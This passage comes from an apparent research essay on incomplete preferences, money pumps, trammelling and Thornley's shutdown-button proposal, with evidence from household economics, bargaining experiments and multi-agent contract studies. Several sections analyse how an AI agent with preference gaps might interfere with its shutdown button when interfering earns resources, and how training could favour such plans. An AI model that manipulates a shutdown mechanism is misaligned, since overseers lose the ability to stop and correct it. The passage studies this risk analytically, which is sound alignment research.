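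Petersen distinguishes two kinds of money pump. In a *forcing* pump, the agent's preferences compel it to take every step. In a *non-forcing* pump, its preferences merely allow the steps, as when an agent with gaps takes the anchovy and then the mushroom. An agent is *unexploitable* if it is immune to the forcing kind and *opportunistic* if it is immune to both. When there is no uncertainty, even a shortsighted agent that uses Strong Maximality is unexploitable, because a forcing pump would need a strict preference inside a cycle. Opportunism takes foresight, and what the agent needs depends on how it handles a series of choices:

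- A *naive* chooser picks an acceptable plan, takes the first step, and then plans afresh. If it knows the whole decision tree and no chance is involved, Dynamic Strong Maximality guarantees that it ends with a strongly maximal outcome, and it may end with any of them. The guarantee of consistent planning extends to cases with chance, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
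- A *sophisticated* chooser reasons backwards from the end, predicting its own later choices. This breaks down if it would find several choices acceptable at some later point, so Petersen uses a procedure from Wlodek Rabinowicz that solves the problem once for each acceptable choice and compares the solutions. Strong Maximality alone doesn't make this chooser opportunistic, but the dynamic rule does. It also works when probabilities depend on the agent's later plans, as they do when someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction.
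- A *resolute* chooser picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else. It can't end up following a plan that was worse from the start, so Petersen omits the proof.

These results cover finite decision trees and agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences and a single set of probabilities. For cases with chance, Petersen represents the agent by a set of functions that score each plan's desirability. The agent prefers one plan to another only when the functions agree, much like a committee whose members each have a veto and care about expected utility.

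### When new options appear

Petersen's guarantees don't yet establish whether the gaps last. He thinks the danger of trammelling, the loss of permissible options through repeated choice, arises when the agent doesn't know that more choices are coming.

Suppose an agent chooses anchovy over pepperoni, expecting no further choices. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap the anchovy for mushroom. The agent knows it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, so an extended version of Petersen's rule requires it to keep the anchovy. It has a preferential gap between anchovy and mushroom but will reliably choose anchovy, so it has been trammelled.

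Petersen limits how far this can go. If the unexpected choices involve only options the agent already knew about, there is no trammelling. If new options appear, the agent stays free to choose between any options it can't compare with one another, as long as it prefers nothing else to any of them. He then divides the options into *comparability classes*, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two in different classes. The best option in each class always stays permissible against the best in the others. So however many choices the agent faces, it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

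These bounds on new options assume that the agent's preferences are transitive and that no chance events occur. The division into classes also requires the strong assumption that comparability is transitive. This assumption fails for John and David's full menu, because they can compare cheese with both mushroom and anchovy but can't compare mushroom with anchovy. The theorem also generally doesn't apply to a committee whose members agree on a worst option, as most groups of people do.

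Thornley's agents can satisfy it, since they have gaps between futures with different shutdown times and can rank futures with the same shutdown time. Suppose the possible futures are shutdown tomorrow with $100, shutdown next year with $1,000, and shutdown next year with $1,100. These form two classes, one for each shutdown time. The agent can always choose between $100 tomorrow and $1,100 next year. But if it passes up the $1,100 for the $100 and someone then unexpectedly offers the $1,000, it has to refuse. It then reliably chooses the earlier shutdown, despite having a gap between the two futures. Petersen concludes that preferences will never become fully complete, and that the remaining question is whether the gaps that disappear matter.

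### Whether the completion has only moved to the start

Petersen and Eric Chen, his co-author for that part, argue that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows its whole decision tree. They distinguish the choices an agent's preferences *permit*, the choices those preferences make *mandatory*, and the choice the agent actually makes. In their example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along, because both options were permissible when it set off.

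Wentworth replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that, for the shutdown problem, he didn't care about the difference between mandatory and actual choices. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at time zero and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought this "frontloads all the trammelling" instead of avoiding it. An agent that picked the plan where the button gets pressed would make sure someone pressed it, and an agent that picked the other plan would stop its operators from pressing it.

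Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, since an agent offered mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy might take anchovy today and pepperoni tomorrow. He cares about what is permissible at the outset because it shows which futures the agent doesn't mind switching between, and Thornley's proposal needs an agent that doesn't mind shifting probability from one shutdown time to another. He agreed that this isn't enough to make an agent allow shutdown, which is why the proposal has other requirements.

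An example that Petersen gave another commenter, recast here with pizza toppings, helps to separate the two claims. An agent will get two pizzas. It first chooses between a mushroom pizza and an anchovy pizza with extra cheese, then between a pepperoni pizza and a plain anchovy pizza. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom and anchovy with extra cheese to plain anchovy, but has a gap between either anchovy pizza and either of the other two. It prefers one pair of pizzas to another if it can match each pizza in the first pair with one in the second so that one is better than its partner and the other is no worse.

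The pair of mushroom and plain anchovy loses to the pair of pepperoni and extra-cheese anchovy, and the other three pairs are all permissible. An agent with complete preferences could find all three permissible only if they tied. Mushroom would then tie with extra-cheese anchovy, and plain anchovy would tie with pepperoni. But pepperoni beats mushroom and extra-cheese anchovy beats plain anchovy, so pepperoni would have to beat itself, which is impossible. Therefore no complete ranking of the toppings permits exactly the pairs this agent permits.

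However, if the agent takes the mushroom first, it has to take the pepperoni second. Its choices then fit a complete ranking with pepperoni on top. Wentworth is therefore right about any single run, though Petersen is right about the range of things the agent might do. The single run matters more to someone worried about a particular AI system interfering with a particular button.

### Two subagents and a button

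Wentworth then described Thornley's agent as two subagents. One always prefers that the button is pressed, ranks the futures in which it is, and is indifferent among the rest. The other has the same preferences with pressed and unpressed swapped. He expected the subagents to trade, which would lead the system to manipulate the button.

A small example shows how. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the agent has to plan before it knows which one it will face:

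| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Not pressed, $1,000 | Pressed, $1,000 |
| Interfere | Pressed, $1,100 | Not pressed, $1,100 |

Suppose each subagent assigns utility 0 to any future on the wrong side of the button, 2 to the right side with $1,000, and 3 to the right side with $1,100. In each situation taken separately, one subagent would veto interfering. But if they agree to interfere in both, each has an expected utility of 1.5 instead of 1, because the chance of a press is still one half and the agent earns an extra $100 either way. If interfering cost money, so that the bottom row paid $900, both subagents would reject it. Thornley's argument that the agent won't spend resources on the button covers that case, but not the one in the table, where interfering earns money.

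Petersen replied that his results don't involve subagents. He distinguished a single agent with incomplete preferences from an agent built out of several bargainers, and thought collusion was the main initial obstacle to building the second kind. Wentworth expected the difference not to matter, because whenever the subagents would trade, a single agent with the same preferences would precommit to act the same way, though he admitted he had never worked through the math. Petersen asked for an example of a precommitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer to following his rule, and said his theorems showed there couldn't be one.

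Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't settle the dispute, because an agent without subagents can still notice that its preferences split into parts it can trade off against each other. If nobody can improve on what Petersen's agent does, that may be because it already makes these trades. In the single-sweetening money pump that starts from mushroom, the agent has to take the anchovy because of the pepperoni that comes later, so it reliably chooses one of two options between which it has a gap. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either anchovy or pepperoni.

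The button table supports the commenter. Both utility functions favor interfering, so an agent that compares plans as Petersen's does can't choose to leave the button alone in both situations. It has no precommitment to make, because its rule already excludes the plan that a contract would replace. Being indifferent to when shutdown happens also gives it no reason to refuse, since interfering doesn't change the overall chance of shutdown.

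Wentworth eventually put his question in terms of behavior. He wants an agent that won't spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it from being pressed, but will spend them to get better results whether or not it is pressed. He asked whether capable agents that follow Petersen's rule would keep behaving that way. Petersen thought his bounds were grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both his rule and Thornley's other requirements.

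### Where the contract's gain appears

The same question arises for the pizza contract. Take the original two-offer game again, in which only David's waiver is left to chance and applies two times in three. Now fix the starting topping, both offers and the draw, and compare the final pizza with and without the contract:

| What happens | Without | With | Chance (in 54ths) | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
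| Start with mushroom, at least one offer of anchovy, none of pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | 9 | −1 | +2 |
| Start with mushroom, offers of anchovy then pepperoni, David keeps his veto | Pepperoni | Anchovy | 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Start with anchovy, at least one offer of pepperoni, David's waiver applies | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 10 | +2 | −1 |
| Anything else | Same | Same | 34 | 0 | 0 |

The contract either changes nothing or replaces one topping with another that the committee can't compare with it. It never turns a mushroom pizza into a pepperoni one. Each man's gain of 1/6 appears only when the rows are added up, with anchovy gaining ten cases and losing ten, mushroom losing nine, and pepperoni gaining nine.

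No plan does better than keeping the vetoes in any single case, because a committee that keeps them never ends this game with a topping it likes less than one it could have had. Thornley's rule, applied to the final toppings, therefore allows the committee to keep its vetoes.

Applied to expected utilities, the rule does reject the agent's original way of trading, and the agent can get the gain without any contract or random draw. Suppose it plans to take the anchovy if it starts with mushroom and is offered mushroom and then anchovy, and to take the pepperoni if it starts with anchovy and is offered mushroom and then pepperoni. Each case has a probability of 1/18, and in all other cases the agent trades as before. The chance of anchovy stays the same, while the chance of mushroom falls by 1/18 and the chance of pepperoni rises by 1/18. The plan is therefore better by every utility function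 that ranks pepperoni above mushroom.

The agent has to treat both trades as parts of one plan. Refusing the anchovy is acceptable by itself, since it fits a plan that ranks pepperoni first and anchovy last. Keeping the anchovy is also acceptable by itself, since it fits a plan that ranks anchovy first. But an agent disposed to do both passes up the gain, even though watching it play one game would never reveal a mistake. Guaranteeing that every choice belongs to some acceptable plan doesn't prevent this, so an agent that replans at each step also has to stick to the plan it started with.

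If John and David can enforce the contract, they will sign it, because each maximizes expected utility and expects to gain. Each accepts a small loss in some cases for a larger gain in others. When a single agent has gaps in its preferences, no one involved maximizes expected utility, so the argument depends on whether the agent should care about overall odds when it has no preference between the results in any particular case.

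### Whether the odds should decide

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines this conflict. The principle of Stochastic Dominance requires a rational agent to prefer any gamble that stochastically dominates the alternative, and so to sign the contract. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent may lack a preference for one gamble over another if, however things turn out, it won't prefer the first gamble's result, so it may decline the contract.

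Their standard case, which philosophers call *Opaque Sweetening*, has the same form as the button table. You have a gap between being a lawyer and being a poet, and an extra dollar for either career doesn't close it. One gamble makes you a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other makes you a poet with an extra dollar on heads and a lawyer with an extra dollar on tails. The second gamble gives you the same chance of each career with better pay, but whichever way the coin lands, you won't prefer its result to the first gamble's.

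One argument for Statewise Maximality is that you may defer to your better-informed self. Once you know how the coin landed, you won't prefer the sweetened gamble's result, so you needn't prefer that gamble now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that not every attitude carries back this way. Suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $3 on tails, and another pays the reverse. You know you won't be indifferent between the results after the toss, but you should be indifferent between the gambles now. Someone who appeals to deference therefore has to explain why a lack of preference carries back when a lack of indifference doesn't.

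Another argument is that gambles matter only as a means to outcomes you prefer, and the sweetened gamble can't get you one. If this means that a case counts for nothing whenever you have no preference between the results, the reasoning leads to circular preferences. Take three equally likely cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
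| Second gamble | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Third gamble | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

The first gamble beats the second in case 1, and there is a gap between them in the other two cases. The second beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that a gap doesn't make a case neutral, because there are still considerations on each side. In the careers example, the fulfillment you lose if the coin lands one way you gain if it lands the other, and the money favors the sweetened gamble. Similarly, John's and David's interests in the contract conflict in each row, but each person's interests favor signing when added up over all the rows.

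They also argue directly for Stochastic Dominance in these cases. Suppose that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, you don't care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. This seems safe, since no gap is involved. It means that you don't mind swapping mushroom and cheese between two equally likely cases, or anchovy and cheese. Now compare four gambles over three equally likely cases:

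| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| Second | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Third | Anchovy | Cheese | Mushroom |
| Fourth | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |

Each gamble differs from the one above it by one such swap, and the remaining case stays the same. By the *Sure-Thing Principle*, you can ignore a case in which two gambles give the same result, so you are indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, you are indifferent between the first and the last. Both give cheese in case 3, so you can ignore that case too. You therefore don't mind swapping mushroom and anchovy between two equally likely cases, even though you can't compare mushroom with anchovy.

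A gamble that gives mushroom on heads and anchovy on tails is now as good as one that gives anchovy on heads and mushroom on tails. Replacing the mushroom in the second gamble with pepperoni leaves the heads outcome the same and makes the tails outcome better, so you must prefer the new gamble to both of the others.

To resist the conclusion, an agent has to give up transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle, or indifference to which side of a coin yields which of two comparable outcomes. Some people reject the Sure-Thing Principle because many human choices violate it. But Petersen's assumptions about chance already rule out an agent that declines the contract, so nobody can use his theorems to defend such an agent. Francis and Gustafsson think it is far from clear that incomplete preferences are rational.

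Other principles about gambles can conflict with having gaps at all. *Negative Dominance*, which sounds natural for an agent that cares only about outcomes, says that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, show that this principle rules out gaps in rankings of whole populations if a gamble that improves each person's own odds must also rank higher. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, and an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to compare the sure package with either outcome of the gamble and still prefer it to the gamble, which averages $150,000 and 30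 days.

Declining the contract also becomes harder to defend if the agent plays many times. Suppose John and David play a thousand games, with a fresh draw for each, and add up their utilities. Both totals are almost certain to be higher with the contract, so the committee would prefer the contract's result in nearly every case, not just on average. Statewise Maximality would still permit the committee to decline, because one of the men does worse with the contract in a few unlucky runs.

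These arguments concern what a rational agent may do, but an AI system will do what its training disposes it to do. Training on average reward over many episodes pushes a system to improve its overall odds, whatever philosophers conclude about single cases. Designers who want the system to keep its preference gaps have to make sure the reward doesn't favor plans like the one that interferes with the button in both situations.

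## Evidence from households, markets and bargaining experiments

Unlike a single agent, the members of a group have to agree on a better plan before they can adopt it. Wentworth and Lorell challenged economists by arguing that if groups fail to agree, somebody should be getting rich by selling them the missing contracts. Economists have tested how fully families, villages and laboratory groups capture the gains from agreement, and computer scientists have more recently run similar tests on AI systems that can sign contracts with one another.

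### Couples

Economists often treat a household as though it were one person with one utility function. This has two consequences that spending data can test. The first is *income pooling*, meaning that purchases depend on the household's total income and not on who earned it. The second is *symmetry* in how the household responds to price changes. Suppose the price of wine rises by a cent an ounce, and the household gets just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. If it then buys two more ounces of bread, it must buy two more ounces of wine when the price of bread rises by a cent an ounce instead, with the same kind of compensation.

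Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested the predictions of symmetry and income pooling on Canadian spending surveys. They rejected both for two-person households but did not reject symmetry for people living alone.

Browning and Chiappori then tested a weaker theory, which assumes only that couples make efficient (undominated) decisions. Such a couple maximizes a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, but the weights may change with prices and incomes. A price change then has two effects. One is the effect it would have if the weights stayed the same, which is symmetric. The other comes from the shift in weights, which moves purchases towards one partner's tastes. Since a couple has only one relative weight, the second effect on any good equals how far the price change moves the weight multiplied by how far the weight moves purchases of that good.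 This limits how a couple can depart from symmetry, although the limit can be tested only if the data cover at least five goods. The couples' data didn't violate any of the theory's restrictions.

An efficient couple can therefore fail to behave like one agent. Suppose John and David live together on $1,000 a month, and each man's utility is the logarithm of the money they spend on him. When John earns $600 and David earns $400, they spend $600 on John and $400 on David. When David gets a raise and John takes an equal pay cut, they spend $400 on John and $600 on David. Their purchases change even though prices and their total income haven't, so no single utility function over the household's purchases fits them. Nobody could sell them a contract to change the split in either situation, because any other split would hurt one of them.

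This answers part of Wentworth and Lorell's challenge, since a group without a single utility function may have no gains left for a dealmaker to collect. Here, a gain exists only before John and David know who will earn more. If each is equally likely to be the one with $600, a guaranteed $490 would give him the same average utility, so he would give up about $10 a month to guarantee an equal split. A seller would have to arrange and enforce the contract for less than $20 a month. With incomes of $900 and $100, a guaranteed $300 would give each man the same average utility, so he would give up as much as $200.

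Later work looked at what moves the weights. Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found in *Income and Outcomes* that among Canadian couples without children, spending on each partner depends significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages and on their lifetime wealth. The study assumed efficiency, so it isn't evidence for efficiency. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) explain in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* that efficiency can be tested even when prices don't vary, by using facts about a couple that affect the weights but not the partners' tastes. Suppose that shifting some income to John makes the couple spend $6 more on books and $3 less on wine. If the couple is efficient, a change in another such fact that makes them spend $2 more on books must also make them spend $1 less on wine, because both changes work only through the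 same weight.

Some households fail tests of efficiency. In Burkina Faso, families used significantly less farming input on plots that women cultivated than on otherwise similar plots that men cultivated. They could presumably have grown more in total by moving some inputs to the women's plots, and then shared the extra crop.

These results are weak evidence about whether one couple's weights change over time. Spending surveys usually interview new households each time, so each couple might have settled on fixed weights when they married, with higher earners getting more weight. Unlike the subagents of a single agent, partners can also leave each other, which is probably one reason why their earnings affect their bargaining power.

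The result for people living alone bears more directly on single minds, because Wentworth proposed in 2019 that the committee model fits humans especially well. On this test, people living alone look like ordinary utility maximizers. But the surveys record what people bought, not which swaps they would have refused. Grocery purchases don't show whether someone can compare two careers, and a person who consistently settles gaps in their preferences by habit could also pass the test.

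### Villages

If the members of a group insure each other fully, their weights stay fixed, and one can test for this. Suppose John's weight is always 1.5 times David's. John then gets 60% of whatever they have between them, whoever earned it, and if their total falls by 10%, spending on each man falls by 10%. A member's own income should therefore not affect spending on him once the group's total is taken into account. The test doesn't require knowing the weights, because they determine each member's share of the total but don't affect the percentage change in spending.

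In *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, Townsend (1994) ran a test of this kind on three poor villages in southern India, where farming is risky. The data rejected full insurance statistically, but Townsend called it "a surprisingly good benchmark". Each household's consumption moved with the village average, and its own income, sickness or unemployment had little further effect. In this respect, the villages acted almost like one agent with fixed weights.

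Other researchers find less insurance. In rural India, payments between households could in principle remove 40% to 90% of the risk to their incomes, but by some estimates they remove much less, even within a caste. Part of the disagreement is about how to test for insurance. A family that minds risk less than its neighbors should take on more of the village's ups and downs in return for higher average consumption. If such families also tend to have incomes that rise and fall with the village's, the simple test will wrongly reject full insurance. In Thai villages, researchers who allowed for differences in risk tolerance could not reject it.

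Even a perfect result wouldn't prove that villagers had struck a deal, since a family can steady its consumption by itself if it saves in good years and sells livestock in bad ones. Villagers will also need loans and gifts from the same neighbors again, which gives them ways to hold each other to a deal that the subagents of one mind may lack. But the evidence suggests that people can keep their weights nearly fixed without a formal contract, at least when the gains are large and they expect to go on dealing with each other.

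### Vetoes in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the voting rule and keep everything else the same. In Miller and Vanberg (2013), *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, 48 Oxford students played in groups of three, and each group had £20 to split. Each member proposed a split, everyone voted on all three, and the computer picked one proposal at random to count. If it failed, the pot shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Passing a proposal took two of the three votes in half the sessions and all three in the other half. Each student played 15 paid rounds with changing partners.

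Groups passed 87% of first-round proposals under majority rule and 70% under unanimity, whereas standard theory predicts no delay under either rule, because the proposer can offer the others just enough to make them accept. Each first-round failure cost the group £2, so the average loss per group was about £0.26 under majority rule and £0.60 under unanimity. These losses are at most 3% of the pot, not counting any from later rounds.

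Unanimity would cause more failures even if nobody voted differently, because one more person must agree, but people also voted differently. When an offer gave them about 30% of the pot, which is what they could expect on average from waiting, they rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that rejecting an offer is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave you out. In the last ten rounds under majority rule, 78% of proposals gave one person nothing, whereas under unanimity almost everyone got at least 30%.

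Miller and Vanberg (2014) found in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* that larger groups fail to agree more often under both majority and unanimity rule, and that unanimity causes more delay in small and large groups alike. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of talking raised the chance that the game would end without a deal, but groups still talked longer under unanimity. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, analyze a game in which a failed round can end the talks. Under unanimity, a player's predicted payoff always rises with what they would get if the talks collapsed, and John's and David's vetoes work in the same way.

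The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people who don't yet know which side of future disputes they will be on may unanimously agree to give up their vetoes, because the delays would harm them more than the vetoes would protect them. This is a second reason to trade vetoes away, but doing so needn't produce a utility function. Suppose three people rank toppings in the orders pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom; anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni; and mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy. By majority vote, they prefer pepperoni to anchovy, anchovy to mushroom, and mushroom to pepperoni. A trader could charge them a small fee for each swap until they were back to the topping they started with. A committee that replaces its vetoes with majority voting may therefore lose its protection against money pumps.

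The experiments don't test the pizza contract. Every split of the £20 made all three students at least as well off as no deal, so they were only deciding how to share a gain. The students were also strangers who wanted money for themselves, whereas a subagent that represents part of an agent's preferences has no reason to act tough.

### Why gains go untaken

Under ideal conditions, which real markets don't meet, a market would act as Wentworth and Lorell expect. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) describes the standard theorem. If people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and effects on third parties, and if trading is free and nobody has private information or market power, the outcome is efficient and maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights depend on what each person owned at the start, which fits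 Wentworth's 2019 point that a market's behavior depends on how its wealth is distributed.

If working out the random pizza contract is more trouble for either man than he expects it to be worth, they won't sign. A single agent doesn't have to negotiate, but it may still have to use computation to find a better plan, and a developer who changes it through training has to pay for the training.

**Private information.** In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that secrets alone can prevent efficient trade. In their theorem, one person owns an object and another may want to buy it. Each knows how much they value it themselves, but knows only the probabilities for the other. The theorem assumes the following:

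- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both people want to maximize their expected gain in money.
- Each can refuse to take part after learning their own value.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

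Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A procedure could get honest answers by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither could gain by lying, since their own answer affects whether they trade but not the price they face. But each would collect the whole gain from the trade, so an outsider would have to contribute an amount equal to that gain, which averages $16.67. No other efficient procedure needs a smaller subsidy. Without a subsidy, they do best by trading only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. They then trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, and their combined gain averages $14.06 instead of $16.67.

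This theorem doesn't rule out the random contract, though some readers have raised it as an objection to the contract argument. For that contract, the men need to know only each other's rankings and the odds of each offer. Private information causes trouble when they choose among several contracts, because David can exaggerate his love of anchovy to get better terms. Efficient procedures also exist if people commit before they learn their own values, as the pizza contract requires.

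A single agent with incomplete preferences has no members who could keep secrets from each other. The theorem might apply to an AI system made of several models, if each model received different information and was rewarded in training for a different goal.

**Unenforceable promises.** After an unlucky draw, John will keep to the contract only if something makes him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that courts can enforce contracts, and so can people who cut off a valuable relationship with someone who cheats. A single agent could instead change its preferences or keep to its plan, but that requires some way to bind its later choices. An AI system that makes each decision afresh, with no record of its plan, may not have one.

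**Incomplete contracts.** Contracts rarely cover everything that might happen. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, people may fail to think of some situations, find it too costly to write terms for others, or leave out terms that no court could check. They may also plan to renegotiate once they know more, or one side may keep quiet about a gap because raising it would give away a secret. If John and David's contract mentions only whole pizzas and someone offers them one that is half mushroom and half anchovy, each can again veto that offer. If they then renegotiate, the old contract determines what each can fall back on.

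This problem does apply to a single AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an incomplete contract to a reward function that rewards the wrong behavior in situations its designers didn't consider. An agent might likewise come out of training with complete preferences over the choices it met there and gaps elsewhere.

### Learning agents that can sign contracts

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents make contracts with each other. The agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and a contract moves reward from one agent to another depending on what they do. One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts, so each has a veto.

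Their simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each lose 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they sign a contract that makes a defector give the other agent 1.5 points, an agent who cooperates loses 1 point when the other cooperates and 1.5 when the other defects. An agent who defects loses 1.5 and 2 in the same two cases. Both therefore cooperate and lose 1 point each instead of 2, so both gain by signing.

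Christoffersen and colleagues proved that agents end up maximizing the sum of their rewards if they can see everything that happens and choose from a wide enough range of contracts. The weights are always equal because agents can transfer reward to each other without loss. John and David have no common unit to transfer in this way. The theorem also requires that only one agent can propose contracts, and that agent keeps the entire gain from the contract. If two agents can propose, one may use its contract to improve its fallback position before the other makes an offer, and the group may not reach the maximum total reward.

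The payments let agents make changes that vetoes would otherwise block. In one test, cars approached a merge with an ambulance behind them. For each step of delay, the ambulance lost 100 points and each car lost 1. Letting the ambulance through made the cars worse off, but the ambulance could pay them to do it. In another game, agents ate apples that grew only if someone cleaned a nearby river, and the others could pay up to 0.2 points for each piece of garbage an agent removed.

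Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents. In the simplest games, contracts did far better than training each agent separately. Ordinary learning methods did badly with contracts in the harder games, so the researchers first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts and then let them learn which to propose and accept. With this method, the agents' total reward in the harder games usually matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to run all of them. An exception was a game with two agents and plenty of apples, where separate training did best. The researchers designed each set of contracts by hand and left a single number for the agents to choose.

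*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that reward transfers may not be possible in practice. In its method, each agent proposes a plan for itself and then decides whether to commit to it. This is closer to the pizza contract than a reward transfer is, but Christoffersen and colleagues had already noted that selfish agents will commit to actions only if everyone gains without payments. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), agents promise each other to cut methane and lose a fixed number of points if they fall short. Such a penalty binds an agent only if it exceeds what the agent would lose by keeping the promise.

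Recent experiments use language models, which can write their own contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, with instructions to maximize their own points. Besides contracts, it tested repeating the game with the same partner, showing each player its partners' past behavior, and letting players hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone could see. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

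| | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 7% | 2% |
| Past behavior shown | 23% to 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated game | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Each model proposed a contract, and the players voted on which one to offer. The large differences surprised Tewolde and colleagues because, in theory, all the methods except the weaker version of showing past behavior can support full cooperation among rational players. They also note that the bad outcome remains stable, since a player gains nothing by accepting a contract that everyone else rejects.

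*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts in a board game in which two players need each other's colored chips to reach a goal. Players can promise to pay for each other's moves but can break these promises. On average, six language models earned 77% of the maximum joint reward without contracts and 89% with contracts that a program enforced automatically. The results come from one run per board for every model but one.

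On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger players often accepted equal exchanges of chips when they could have asked for more. An incomplete contract can also get in the way of later deals. When both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with an automatically enforced contract, 61% without a contract and 46% with a contract written in ordinary language. The players' contracts typically covered too few squares, and players with ordinary-language contracts were less willing to make the extra trades they needed.

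In all these experiments, the researchers gave each player its own goal, a way to propose contracts and an outside system to enforce them. The results don't show that parts of a single network have separate goals, or that they would find a way to trade if they did. But the players in the board game were two copies of the same model, and sharing all their parameters did not by itself make their promises reliable. Without contracts, copies of the smallest Qwen model failed to make 94% of the payments they had promised each other, while copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to make 1%.

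## How training rules combine several reward models

Reward models can't strike deals, unlike the agents in the contract experiments. If several reward models end up working like one utility function, the cause is either the developers' rule for combining their scores or the optimizer, which adjusts the policy to satisfy that rule. This is the third route to complete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?*, in which an outside process shapes the preferences.

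Suppose two reward models, A and B, score three responses to the same prompt:

| | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 3 |
| X-plus | 8 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 8 |

Both models score X-plus above X, but they disagree about how Y compares with X-plus and with X. The three responses are therefore related in the same way as mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy.

### Rules that give each response one number

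Most rules combine the reward models' scores into a single number. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a function that does this a *scalarization function*. Any such function ranks every pair of responses, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Developers who use one therefore make the committee's preferences complete before training starts.

The most common rule is a weighted sum, w·A + (1 − w)·B, where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. X scores 3 + 4w, X-plus scores 4 + 4w and Y scores 8 − 5w. Y ranks first if w is below 4/9, second if w is between 4/9 and 5/9, and last if w is above 5/9. The mean is the case where w is ½.

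Another rule uses the lowest score that any model gives. A third takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) to penalize disagreement. The variance is 4 for X and X-plus and 6.25 for Y.

| Rule | X | X-plus | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Minimum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean minus ½ × variance | 3 | 4 | 2.375 |

All three rules rank every pair. The minimum gives X and Y the same score, which is a tie rather than a preferential gap, because raising B's score for X from 3 to 3.1 would put X ahead.

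A complete ranking may still conflict with the models' unanimous scores. With λ at ½, the penalty rule gives 3.5 to a response that scores 5 from A and 3 from B, which ranks it above X even though A scores X higher and B scores them the same. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) takes each model's weight to be the rate at which the combined number changes with that model's score, and requires these weights to be positive. At X, the penalty rule's weights are −½ for A and 1½ for B, so a higher score from A lowers the combined number.

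Taking the minimum has a similar problem when a policy mixes its responses. A policy that gives X half the time and Y half the time averages 5 from A and 5.5 from B, but its average minimum is 3. The rule would rank it below a policy that always gives a response scoring 4 from both models, even though the second policy has a lower average from each model. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule of this kind that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum will conflict with the models' shared ranking of some pair of gambles.

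### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the penalty

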